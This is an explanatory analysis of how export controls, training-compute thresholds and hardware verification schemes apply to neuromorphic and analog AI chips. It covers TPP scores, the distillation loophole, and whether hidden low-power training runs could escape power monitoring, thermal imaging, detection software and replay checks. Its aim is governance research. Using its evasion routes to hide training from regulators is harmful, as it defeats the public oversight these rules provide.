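Extropic's Z1 would score well above the threshold under this method if it were treated as analog. Each pbit has 16 neighbors, 16 connection settings and a bias, so N is 33 and each update counts as 65 operations. If all 269,568 pbits update 50 million times a second, the chip performs 876 trillion operations a second, which gives an analog score of about 7,000. The rule would have covered the chip only if it also had the fast links to other chips, and Extropic designed it long after the bureau had replaced this text.

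### The 2023 formula

One commenter on the 2022 rule complained that only a few experts could fully understand it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) disagreed, but said it was changing 3A090 "to simplify the calculations required". The bureau did not mention analog or spiking chips in its reply.

The new text dropped the 2N − 1 count, the paragraph on analog units, the list of unit types and the condition on links to other chips. It scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

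TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is the length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, its highest score counts. Exporters must use the chip's speed on dense matrices, so skipping zeros doesn't raise its score.

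The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of certain parts of the chip in square millimetres. The entry covers a chip that meets any of these tests:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

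Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centers. For data-center chips in the two lower rows, an exporter may be able to notify the bureau instead of applying for a license.

### Scores for the H100 and NorthPole

Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives a speed of 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second for Nvidia's H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. That is 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulate computations, so the H100's score is:

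TPP = 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

The H100's processor die has an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 19.4. The chip's total processing performance and its performance density are both more than three times the highest thresholds.

NorthPole's published speed works out at 210 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 105 trillion multiply-accumulate computations:

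TPP = 2 × 104.86 × 8 = 1,678

The result is the same at 4 or 2 bits, because the chip does twice as many operations each time the numbers halve in length. IBM's published speed for a rack of 288 cards implies a slightly lower score of 1,597 per chip. One figure is just above the 1,600 threshold and the other just below it, but the difference has no effect because NorthPole's density is too low for the control to apply. The chip measures 795 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 2.1, and a chip with its TPP would need at least 3.2.

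NorthPole misses the thresholds by a modest margin. If IBM ran the same chip 43% faster, its TPP would reach 2,400 and its density 3.0, and 3A090.b.1 would cover it. The rule would also cover the present chip if IBM could fit it onto 524 square millimetres. Memory takes up much of NorthPole's area, which lowers its density. Neither TPP nor density counts how quickly the chip reads that memory, the feature that makes it good at running language models.

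The scores also apply to each chip separately. A full NorthPole rack has a combined TPP of about 483,000, about the same as 30 H100s. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers only if they contain a chip covered by 3A090, so the rack appears to fall outside both.

Chips below the 3A090 thresholds may still fall under a weaker entry, 3A991, which covers any otherwise unlisted chip that performs at least 8 trillion operations a second. NorthPole and Lightmatter's processor exceed that speed. This entry mainly restricts exports to a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, though other rules can require a license for particular buyers or uses in other countries.

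### Older manufacturing processes

The "applicable die area" used to calculate performance density includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors. In these transistors, which most factories adopted at around 16 or 14 nanometres, the channel that carries the current stands up like a fin and the switch wraps around it. In older, planar transistors, the channel lies flat on the chip's surface.

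When a package combines both kinds of die, only the non-planar area counts in calculating its density. For example, a package with a TPP of 2,000, a non-planar die of 500 square millimetres and a planar die of the same size has a density of 4.0, not 2.0, so 3A090.b.2 covers it.

If every die is planar, the applicable area is zero and the formula divides by zero. The most likely reading is that the density tests do not apply, which leaves only the TPP threshold of 4,800. Under that reading, a company could export a planar data-center chip with a TPP of 4,700 without a license under 3A090. Such a chip would be hard to make, because planar transistors are larger and slower. NorthPole reaches a TPP of only 1,678 on a very large non-planar die.

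The distinction between planar and non-planar processes matters more for unusual designs. Under the same assumptions, Z1 performs 216 trillion multiply-accumulate computations a second, so its TPP would be about 3,450 with 8-bit connection settings. Z1 covers at most 144 square millimetres. If it were made on a non-planar process, its density would be about 24 and the strictest tier would cover it. If it were made on a planar process, which includes most mature nodes, it would not be covered. The estimate also depends on whether the bureau would treat a pbit's noisy response to its neighbors as multiplication and addition in a digital unit.

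### Does the current text cover analog chips?

The entry covers chips "having one or more digital processing units", which seems to exclude a purely analog chip. The bureau once had a paragraph for analog units and removed it, which supports this reading.

Other parts of the text leave room for doubt. A note still lists "neural processors" and "in-memory processors" among the chips that 3A090 covers, although in-memory processors can also be digital. Most analog AI chips also need digital circuits for attention and other steps, and one digital processing unit is enough to bring a chip within the entry's opening words. The chip's TPP is then the total for "all processing units", without the word "digital". A crossbar multiplies and accumulates, so its operations could count toward that total.

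The bit length of a crossbar would also be ambiguous. An exporter could use the 8 bits of a typical input converter or the 3 or 4 bits to which the weights are accurate, and using 8 would at least double the score. A maker who needed certainty could ask the bureau to classify the chip.

For the analog chips that exist now, the answer would make no difference, because they score too low on either reading:

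| Chip | TPP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 16-bit numbers |
| IBM's NorthPole | 1,678 | 8-bit numbers |
| Lightmatter's optical processor | 1,048 | 16-bit numbers, if analog work counts |
| IBM and Micron's flash chip | About 23 | 8-bit numbers, if analog work counts |
| Intel's Loihi 2 | About 5 | 8-bit numbers, from Hala Point's synapse rate |

Loihi 2 is digital, so this question does not affect its place in the table. Hala Point's headline speed would give each chip a score of about 139, but that speed appears to include skipped operations, which the formula excludes.

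The question would matter if someone scaled up an analog design. The flash prototype would have to become about 200 times as fast to reach a TPP of 4,800, but a commercial version could contain many more arrays. The 2022 text would clearly have covered such a chip if it also had fast links. Under the current text, the maker could argue that most of the chip's arithmetic does not count toward TPP.

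### Amendments in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security has changed the rules around the formula several times but has kept the formula. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* reprinted 3A090 in February 2025 with the words "digital processing units" and the same thresholds. By then, the entry also covered high-bandwidth memory sold separately from a processor.

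In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made licenses for some exports to China easier to get. Officials had previously refused them by default. They now decide case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An H100 is under both limits. The exporter must meet further conditions, including a test by an independent laboratory, and may ship no more than half as many of the chips to China and Macau as to customers in the United States.

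NorthPole has no DRAM, the type of memory used in high-bandwidth stacks. Its cores read their own memory at 13,000 gigabytes a second, twice the new limit, but the limit's name suggests that it counts only DRAM bandwidth. A much faster successor that needed a license could therefore qualify for case-by-case review however quickly it read its weights.

A larger change took effect on November 19, 2026. Until then, Chinese companies could rent controlled chips in other countries' data centers, because US officials had long held that providing computing power over a network was not an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a license to supply chips to a data center that will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese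 companies. It also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the data-center threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 758 H100s. Twenty-five full NorthPole racks would reach the same total, but they do not appear to count because the new control applies only to chips and computers that entries such as 3A090 and 4A090 already cover.

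The November rule amended the part of the regulations that contains 3A090. Neither the bureau's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes includes a new performance formula or the return of the analog paragraph, so the 2023 tests probably still apply.

### Chips that foreign factories make for Chinese designers

US rules also cover many chips made abroad with American tools or software. A Chinese company that orders chips from a Taiwanese foundry may therefore need US permission, even if no American company designed or sold them.

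The foundry cannot rely on the customer's word alone about a chip's performance. Under the 2025 version of 3A090, it must presume that 3A090.a covers any logic chip that has non-planar transistors or is made on a process of 16/14 nanometres or below. The foundry could overcome this presumption with a data sheet from an approved designer, or by showing that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors and was packaged either by the foundry itself outside China or by an approved company. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit was due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

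NorthPole has about 22 billion transistors, so a similar chip could have passed this test. The November 2026 rule gives designers in China and other countries that need a license for advanced chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption. A Chinese version of NorthPole could therefore face a license requirement at a foreign foundry even though its TPP and density were below the thresholds.

The presumption depends on the manufacturing process, so it could also apply to an analog chip with 14-nanometre logic. It would not apply to the 40-nanometre chips from Peking University, or to a design like SpiNNaker2, which uses 22-nanometre planar transistors.

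### Controls on chipmaking tools

A Chinese factory that makes chips for Chinese customers does not have to export anything, so 3A090 has little direct effect on it. The United States tries to limit such factories by controlling the equipment they buy.

The 2022 rule required licenses for certain advanced chipmaking machines. It also restricted other goods when the exporter knew a Chinese factory would use them to make advanced chips, and it limited the help Americans could give such a factory. Further controls cover parts and equipment for companies that make chipmaking tools, since China could otherwise build its own machines from foreign components. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls partly by arguing that AI built on advanced chips improves the speed and accuracy of military decisions. The bureau's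 *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the rules again.

Many of these restrictions depend on whether a factory makes "advanced-node" chips. Holland & Knight (2024) set out the definition that the bureau adopted that December. It includes logic chips with non-planar transistors or a process of 16/14 nanometres or less, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and DRAM with very small or densely packed cells. Applied to the chips in earlier sections, it gives these results:

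| Chip | Process | Advanced-node chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | Intel 4 | Yes |
| NorthPole | 12 nanometres | Yes |
| IBM and Micron's flash chip | 14-nanometre logic, 3D NAND flash | Yes for the logic, but not for flash with fewer than 128 layers |
| SpiNNaker2 and Darwin 3 | 22 nanometres | No, if the transistors are planar |
| Peking University's analog chips | 40 nanometres | No |

The tool controls therefore cover more than the choke points of EUV and high-bandwidth memory. NorthPole needs neither, but a Chinese factory would still face restrictions on buying new American equipment to make it. The controls cannot remove the machines China already has, which could print such a chip.

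The flash design could avoid the definition more easily. The prototype stores its weights in 48 layers, well below the limit of 128. If engineers moved its logic from 14 nanometres to a planar 28-nanometre process, neither the flash nor the logic would count as advanced. The converters and other support circuits would take up more space. But even if the chip needed four times as much logic silicon, a trillion-weight model would need about 12 logic wafers, plus the flash.

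### Neural computers in entry 4A004

The Commerce Control List covered brain-like machines long before it covered AI accelerators. Entry 4A004 covers three kinds of computer, including optical computers and "neural computers". It comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than 40 countries coordinate export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The United States introduced 3A090, the entry for AI accelerators, on its own. Because 4A004 is a national security control, exporters generally need a license to send the machines it covers to China.

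The list defines a neural computer as a device designed or modified to mimic the behavior of one or more neurons. Its distinguishing feature is hardware that can "modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" between many computing components, based on previous data. The definition sets no minimum speed or size, so whether a machine qualifies does not depend on how powerful it is.

The following table is a reading of that definition, not an official ruling on any of these systems:

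| System | Designed to mimic neurons? | Can its hardware adjust weights from data? | Likely to fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | Yes | Yes, it has learning circuits | Probably |
| BrainScaleS | Yes | Yes, it has learning circuits | Probably |
| SpiNNaker2 | Yes | Through programs on ordinary processors | Unclear |
| NorthPole | Only loosely | No, the weights stay fixed | Probably not |
| Analog chips for inference | Usually not | No, an outside controller sets the weights | Probably not |
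| Ordinary GPU | No | Only through software | No |

The hardware requirement has to exclude capabilities that come from ordinary software. Otherwise, any laptop that trained a small neural network would meet that part of the definition. SpiNNaker2 is harder to classify because its designers built it to simulate neurons, but its learning rules are software.

It is also uncertain whether Loihi 2 meets the definition. The phrase "weights and numbers" could require hardware to change both the number and the strength of its connections. In the object-recognition experiment by Hajizada and colleagues, the chip assigned spare neurons to new examples, which arguably does both. But a stricter reader might say the connections existed from the start and only their weights changed.

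An analog chip that trained itself would be a stronger candidate for the neural computer controls than one that only runs a trained model. It would have the required hardware capability if its circuits changed the conductances in response to data. Its maker could still argue that the chip multiplies matrices and does not mimic neurons.

SpikingBrain falls outside the definition because it is a model that runs on ordinary GPUs. Light-based chips might instead qualify as optical computers, which the list defines as machines that represent data with light and have logic elements based on directly coupled optical devices. Lightmatter's processor and Microsoft's analog optical computer both combine light with electronics, so it is unclear whether either meets the second condition.

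If 4A004 covers Loihi 2, Intel would generally need a license to lend a system to a laboratory in China. Letting a foreign researcher run experiments remotely on a machine in the United States would not normally count as exporting the machine under the older US position on cloud computing, and the November 2026 rule applies only to far larger amounts of computing power.

### Neural network integrated circuits

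A separate entry, 3A001.a.9, covers "neural network integrated circuits". It specifies no speed or size and does not define the term. Taken literally, the term could describe NorthPole, Loihi 2, an analog inference chip and the small AI processor in many phones.

The rest of the list suggests a narrower meaning. Entry 3A991 applies to devices that 3A001 does not control, and its notes name "neural processors" and "in-memory processors" as examples, so at least some chips built for neural networks must fall outside 3A001. The text does not define the boundary, but it might depend on whether the circuit itself has the structure of a neural network. In that case, Loihi 2 would fit 3A001 better than NorthPole, whose cores do general matrix arithmetic.

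The 2023 rule also added paragraphs to several of the older entries, including 3A001 and 4A004, for items that also reach the performance levels in 3A090 or, for computers, 4A090. A neural computer with enough digital processing power would therefore face the AI-chip rules as well. Loihi 2 would need roughly 300 times its TPP to reach even the lowest threshold, so for now any control on it would come from the older entries alone.

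## Training-compute thresholds and the detection of hidden computing

Export controls rate chips by their performance, while training-compute thresholds apply to models, regardless of which chips trained them. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations in the EU and 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in California and New York. These laws therefore treat a model trained on GPUs the same way whatever hardware it later runs on.

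Problems would arise if someone trained a large model on the new hardware itself. Some of the operations might fall outside the legal definitions, but lawmakers could fix that with a few words. Finding the machine would be harder, because it could use so little power. A computer 100 times as energy-efficient as a GPU could exceed California's threshold in three months on about a quarter of a megawatt.

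### How the EU counts operations

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act (European Commission), the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". A floating-point number is a whole number scaled by a power of a fixed base, such as 1.25 stored as 5 × 2^−2. Loihi 2 and NorthPole work mostly with whole numbers, so on a literal reading most of their operations don't count as floating-point operations, and neither do the currents in a crossbar.

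The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count. An annex gives developers two methods and accepts estimates within 30%. The hardware method is:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak operations per second, and U the share of that peak the chips achieved. The other method uses the model's design, which for standard large language models gives an estimate of six operations per weight per training token.

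The hardware method would work badly for an event-driven chip, because the chip's peak rate depends on how much work it skips. Hala Point's headline speed is 26 times the speed implied by its synapse rate, far outside a 30% margin. The method based on the model's design is easier to adapt. Suppose a spiking network runs for four time steps per token, a fifth of its neurons fire at each step, and training skips the silent ones. The total is then 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 times the usual estimate.

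The European Commission (2025) also tells developers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision", so an 8-bit floating-point operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. It is unclear whether this instruction covers integer operations.

If a developer starts from another model's weights, the compute used to produce those weights also counts toward the new model's total. SpikingBrain-7B's total is therefore about 7.7×10^23 FLOP, nearly all of it from Alibaba's original training. But a developer who uses distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an older one, can leave out the older model's training. Suppose a teacher model with a trillion weights took 10^26 FLOP to train and then generated a trillion tokens of private text to train a new spiking model. Generating the text would add about 2×10^24 FLOP to the new model's total, but the 10^26 would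 not count. This loophole also exists on GPUs. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a developer could use it by never releasing the teacher.

### California, New York and the 2023 federal order

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's law, which covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. The law places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

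Adding integers brings in digital neuromorphic chips. Even a simple on-or-off spike should count, because the chip adds a whole-number weight for each one.

Analog multiplication may not count as an operation under a training-compute threshold. A current flowing through a device is not an operation on an integer, although the converter at the end of the column outputs an integer. A crossbar with 512 rows and 512 columns does the work of about 524,000 digital operations but makes only 512 output conversions, so a developer who counted only the conversions would undercount by a factor of about 1,000.

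New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) uses California's wording and takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original version referred to "computational operations" and added a cost test. The original wording could more plausibly have included analog operations. By copying California, New York narrowed its definition much as the Commerce Department narrowed the export rule in 2023.

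The federal *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to report training runs above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Ansari notes that it also covered large computing clusters, with thresholds of 10^20 operations a second for computing and 100 gigabits a second for networking. Reaching the computing threshold would have taken about 130,000 Hala Points. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

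His June 2026 order on AI security instead uses a test that doesn't depend on hardware. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials are to select models through classified tests of their cyber capabilities, and companies can then volunteer them for review before release.

The following table gives the most natural reading of each text. No court or regulator has ruled on these questions.

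| Rule | Threshold | Spikes and integer arithmetic | Analog multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 floating-point operations | Probably not | Probably not |
| California, and New York as amended | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Yes, on digital chips | Probably not |
| New York's original text | 10^26 computational operations, plus a cost test | Yes | Arguably |
| 2023 federal order, rescinded | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Yes, on digital chips | Probably not |

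### What a regulator could count instead

For a crossbar, a regulator could count the multiplications and additions that a digital copy of the network would need. The calculation is simple because the developer knows the size of each array and can log how often the chip uses it.

Operations are harder to count for oscillators. The largest version of Un-0 has about 268 million connections in its main group, so one step of a digital simulation takes at least 5×10^8 operations. A 20-step simulation would need at least 10^10 operations, and a more precise one with 2,000 steps would need at least 10^12. The physical device would do the same thing in both cases, so a regulator would have to specify the precision of the simulation.

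The EU can also act without an exact count of training computation. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act allow it to judge training computation from estimated cost, time and energy. It can also change the threshold to reflect "increased hardware efficiency". California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and consider whether outsiders could verify them.

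A cost threshold has problems too. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing at average cloud prices, according to the California State Assembly. A run of that size takes about 70 million H100-hours, so it would exceed the cost threshold at any price above $1.43 an hour. A new kind of chip that nobody rents out would have no cloud price, and if it were much cheaper to run, an equally capable model trained on it could fall below the threshold.

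### The argument that thresholds do not apply to spikes

Kashif and colleagues argue that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to neuromorphic systems. The thresholds are based on the assumption that more operations mean more capability and risk. An event-driven chip may complete a task with very few floating-point operations, so a regulator who counted only these operations could miss a powerful system.

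A regulator can count a neuromorphic chip's spikes and the additions they cause, even though the chip may do few floating-point operations. The threshold would fail only if a spiking model became dangerous after far fewer operations of any kind. None of the experiments in earlier sections shows this. The backpropagation experiment on the first Loihi trained about 164,000 weights to recognize digits, and SpikingBrain performed worse than the ordinary models it came from.

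Kashif and colleagues have a better argument about systems that keep learning after release. The EU counts compute used for methods intended to improve a model "prior to deployment", and California counts compute used for changes the developer makes. If a robot's chip learned from its surroundings in a customer's home, neither total would clearly include that learning.

The omission would hardly matter for one device. At Hala Point's synapse rate, a Loihi 2 chip does about 2×10^19 operations in a year. A million chips would do 2×10^25, twice the EU's threshold, but this would amount to a large training run only if the devices combined what they had learned into one model. A company that combined it would probably be making a modification that California counts.

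### Energy per inference

Kashif and colleagues propose replacing FLOP with the energy needed for one answer on a standard test, which makers of AI chips for small devices would publish. They report that Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognize a handwritten digit, while a GPU of similar accuracy uses 10 to 30 millijoules, or 4,000 to 12,000 times as much.

Energy use indicates how efficient a chip is, not how dangerous its model is. Two chips that recognize digits can use different amounts of energy, though neither poses a serious risk, and a dangerous model would be as dangerous on an efficient chip as on an inefficient one. A rule that applied to systems with high energy use would stop covering a model once better hardware brought its energy use below the threshold. A rule that applied to systems with low energy use would cover hearing aids and heart monitors.

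The result also depends on how the owner uses the chip. In IBM's NorthPole test, an H100 used about eight times as much energy per token with one user as with 16. Energy per answer also doesn't indicate how many answers a system produces.

Publishing energy-efficiency figures could still help inspectors, who cannot estimate computation from a power reading without knowing how efficient the chips are. They would need the energy per operation during training, not the energy needed to recognize a digit. The EU treats energy use mainly as an environmental matter. It has asked for standards on energy use, but Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency* says they are not yet available.

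### The weight-change ratio

The other proposal from Kashif and colleagues deals with learning on the chip. Many neuromorphic chips, they say, can raise a one-bit flag whenever a learning rule changes a weight. A monitor would sample these flags regularly and calculate:

WTR = ΔW_flags / W_total

ΔW_flags is the number of weights that changed in the period, and W_total is the total number of connections. If 2,000 of a chip's million weights changed, the ratio of ΔW_flags to W_total would be 0.2%. A low, steady ratio suggests a mostly frozen model. A sudden rise could indicate learning, a change in the data or tampering, and an operator could then restrict the system without seeing its weights.

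The ratio would be a useful alarm, but it doesn't measure the size or effect of each change. In the object-recognition experiment on Loihi 2, the chip learned a new example by assigning one spare neuron to it. In a network of 1,000 neurons with the same number of weights each, that would change only 0.1% of the weights, yet the system could recognize something new. A harmless robot, by contrast, might constantly adjust most of its weights to compensate for worn joints.

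Drift is another problem, because conductances in phase-change memory fade even when no learning rule is running, so the flags would stay at zero while the network changed. The owner might also alter the log unless the chip protected it.

A frozen model has a ratio of zero however capable it is, so regulators can't use the ratio to decide which models need regulation. They could use it to help decide when to test a model again. California already requires developers to publish a new transparency report when they release a substantially modified frontier model, and a record of weight changes could provide evidence that a model had been modified.

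### Thresholds as a first filter

The AI researcher Sara Hooker made a broader criticism in 2024 that doesn't depend on unusual hardware. Ansari quotes her statement that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Hooker concludes that fixed thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. For example, a developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, which adds nothing to its training compute.

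Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold is only a first filter, selecting a few models whose capabilities can then be tested. The European Commission accepts that training compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the best approach for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's plans, says thresholds help keep rules narrow and proportionate. It also warns that thresholds go out of date and that laws need a way to update them.

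*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists test scores, revenue, number of users and number of weights as other possible filters. All of these work on any hardware. The advantage of an operation count is that a developer can estimate it before training, when the model's test scores and number of users are still unknown.

A compute threshold fails as a filter when dangerous models can be trained with less compute than it specifies. A new algorithm that needs far fewer operations could cause this, but better hardware alone would not, since a model that takes 10^26 operations to train takes just as many on a chip that uses a hundredth of the energy. By Carlsmith's central estimate, 30 years of human learning takes a hundredth as many operations as California's threshold. If Byrnes is right that someone will find a similarly efficient algorithm, the resulting AI could fall outside both laws while running on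 an ordinary GPU. Hooker's criticism is therefore more serious for brain-like algorithms than for brain-like chips.

### What verification proposals assume about chips

Thresholds currently rely on developers to report how much training compute they use. Ansari examines 20 hardware-related ways of monitoring AI computing, verifying claims about it or enforcing limits, and rates how close each is to use. Governments could already use cloud companies' records, power meters and physical inspections. Chips that securely count their own operations and methods for proving how a model was trained need more research. Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty would need most are among the least developed.

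The treaty proposals in Ansari's survey assume that inspectors can identify the relevant chips. Haydn Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for the most advanced AI chips. Another proposal, the "Global Compute Pause Button", would combine a chip registry with licenses and a cap on the FLOP each chip could perform. Neither plan, as Ansari describes it, has separate provisions for neuromorphic or analog hardware. Ansari also says the survey does not systematically address neuromorphic, quantum or optical computing.

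Some tools for controlling conventional chips could be adapted to neuromorphic and analog hardware. One design adds 10,000 security blocks to a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100, and each would stop working when its allowance ran out. A digital neuromorphic chip could use a similar counter for spikes. An analog chip could count each use of an array, because digital circuits control when the array is used. In both cases, the manufacturer would have to cooperate.

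Methods that replay training are less suitable for analog chips. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, and an inspector later repeats part of the run to check that it leads from one saved version to the next. Noise on an analog chip would make each repetition produce slightly different weights, so the inspector would have to accept larger differences, which would make cheating easier. The method also requires someone to read the weights accurately during training.

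Ansari cites an estimate that controls inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. That estimate assumes leading chip companies do the work. If capable AI chips came from many older factories, a government would have to persuade far more manufacturers to add the controls.

### How much power a hidden training run would use

The European Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations a second for an H100 in its own example. At 40% of that rate, the chip does about 4×10^14 operations a second, and 10^26 operations take 70 million chip-hours. At 700 watts per chip, the run uses about 49 gigawatt-hours:

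70 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts ≈ 49 million kilowatt-hours

To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 32,500 chips, which would draw 23 megawatts. The complete servers would draw about 41 megawatts, not counting cooling.

If another machine did the same work with a hundredth of the energy, the chips' 23 megawatts would fall to 0.23. The table shows how the average draw of the chips alone changes with the size of the run and the efficiency of the hardware:

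| Operations in 90 days | H100s | 10 times as efficient | 100 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, the EU threshold | 2.3 megawatts | 230 kilowatts | 23 kilowatts |
| 10^26, California's threshold | 23 megawatts | 2.3 megawatts | 230 kilowatts |
| 2.5×10^27, recent trend for the largest run | 570 megawatts | 57 megawatts | 5.7 megawatts |

Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari, an average of 150 kilowatts. A run at California's threshold on the most efficient hardware in the table would draw only about 50% more power, although it would take more than 100 times as many operations. Many factories and office buildings use that much power. A developer could reduce the draw to about 56 kilowatts by spreading the run over a year.

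A training run whose size matched the recent trend would still draw several megawatts, but its owner could split it among several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections.

No existing machine comes close to a hundredfold saving in training. NorthPole's advantage of roughly three to nine times applies only to inference, and IBM and Micron's flash chip is 2.6 times as efficient as an H100 at its peak. Hala Point is the largest documented neuromorphic system today. At its measured synapse rate, a developer would need about 17,000 of these systems to do 10^26 operations in 90 days. Together they would draw 44 megawatts at full power, so they would be no easier to hide than a GPU cluster.

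### Which methods would still find it

Power monitoring would fail first. Satellite thermal imaging would fail with it, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Even for GPUs, Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other computing as AI training.

Software that recognizes AI training from a computer's activity was 95% accurate in cooperative tests, using signals such as power draw, network traffic and how busy the chips and their memory were. A chip that stores its weights inside the arithmetic circuits would produce very different memory signals, so the software would need new data. Inspectors would need access to some of these chips before they could train new software for them.

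Cloud companies' records and identity checks would still work for rented machines, whatever chips they contained, but would not reveal a machine that its owner kept in a private building.

Purchases would be a better clue, because energy efficiency doesn't reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If each chip were as fast as an H100 but 100 times as efficient, the developer would still need about 32,500. It would need about 150,000 chips as fast as NorthPole, or 11 million as fast as the flash prototype. Neither NorthPole nor the prototype can train a large model, but an order for similar chips that could might be about that large. Customs records and a chip registry could reveal such an order if officials knew which chips to look for.

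Satellite images of factories would help much less. At NorthPole's size, 150,000 chips would fit on about 2,300 wafers, a small part of a large chip factory's monthly output. The factory's managers would know about the order, but an outside observer would see nothing unusual, so inspectors would need access to order books. This is easier to arrange for the most advanced chips because few facilities make them. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Many more make chips on mature nodes.

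Staff would also know about the project, because people would have to design the chip, write its software, collect the training data and test the model. At present, that work also involves simulations on GPUs. Whistleblower protections are among the main instruments of California's law, and an employee can report a secret training run even if it uses very little electricity.

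## Interpretability tools applied to spiking networks

An inspector who finds a hidden machine still has to work out what its model does. Kashif and colleagues argue that this could be close to impossible for a spiking network. They say the inspector would have to correlate the pulses of millions of neurons, timed to the microsecond, to learn what the network was paying attention to. The result would be "dynamic, non-stationary, and unintelligible in human time". If the chip learns while it runs, its weights may also have changed since the last inspection.

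Kashif and colleagues conclude that neuromorphic systems resist all three common kinds of audit: testing a model's answers from outside, inspecting its weights and activations, and checking the records of how its developers built it. They argue this from how the hardware works and did not test it by trying to interpret a spiking network. Other researchers have tried, with some success on small networks that classify images and other data. No study appears to have explained how a spiking language model reaches its answers.

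### When equal spike counts hide a difference

Most interpretability tools are built for networks in which each unit has one value per input, but a spiking network may encode information in the number of a neuron's pulses (a rate code), their timing (a timing code), or both.

Suppose neurons A and B each fire twice in ten time steps, A at steps 4 and 5 and B at steps 2 and 8. Each sends its spikes to a different receiving neuron with a weight of 0.6. As in the earlier example of a leaky neuron, the receivers keep 90% of their voltage from one step to the next and fire when it reaches 1.

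- A's receiver reaches 0.6 at step 4. At step 5 it reaches 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.14, so it fires.
- B's receiver also reaches 0.6, at step 2, but this leaks away to 0.32 by step 8. The second spike raises it only to 0.92, so it stays silent.

A probe that receives spike counts gets 2 in both cases, so its output can't show which receiver fired. Giving the probe all ten steps separately would solve this example. But in a longer recording, where a pair of spikes can start at any moment, a linear probe would still barely distinguish the two cases, because no single step is more likely to contain a spike in one case than in the other. The probe would need the interval between the spikes as an input.

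*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that a successful probe does not prove that a model uses the information the probe found. With timing codes, a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form the probe cannot use.

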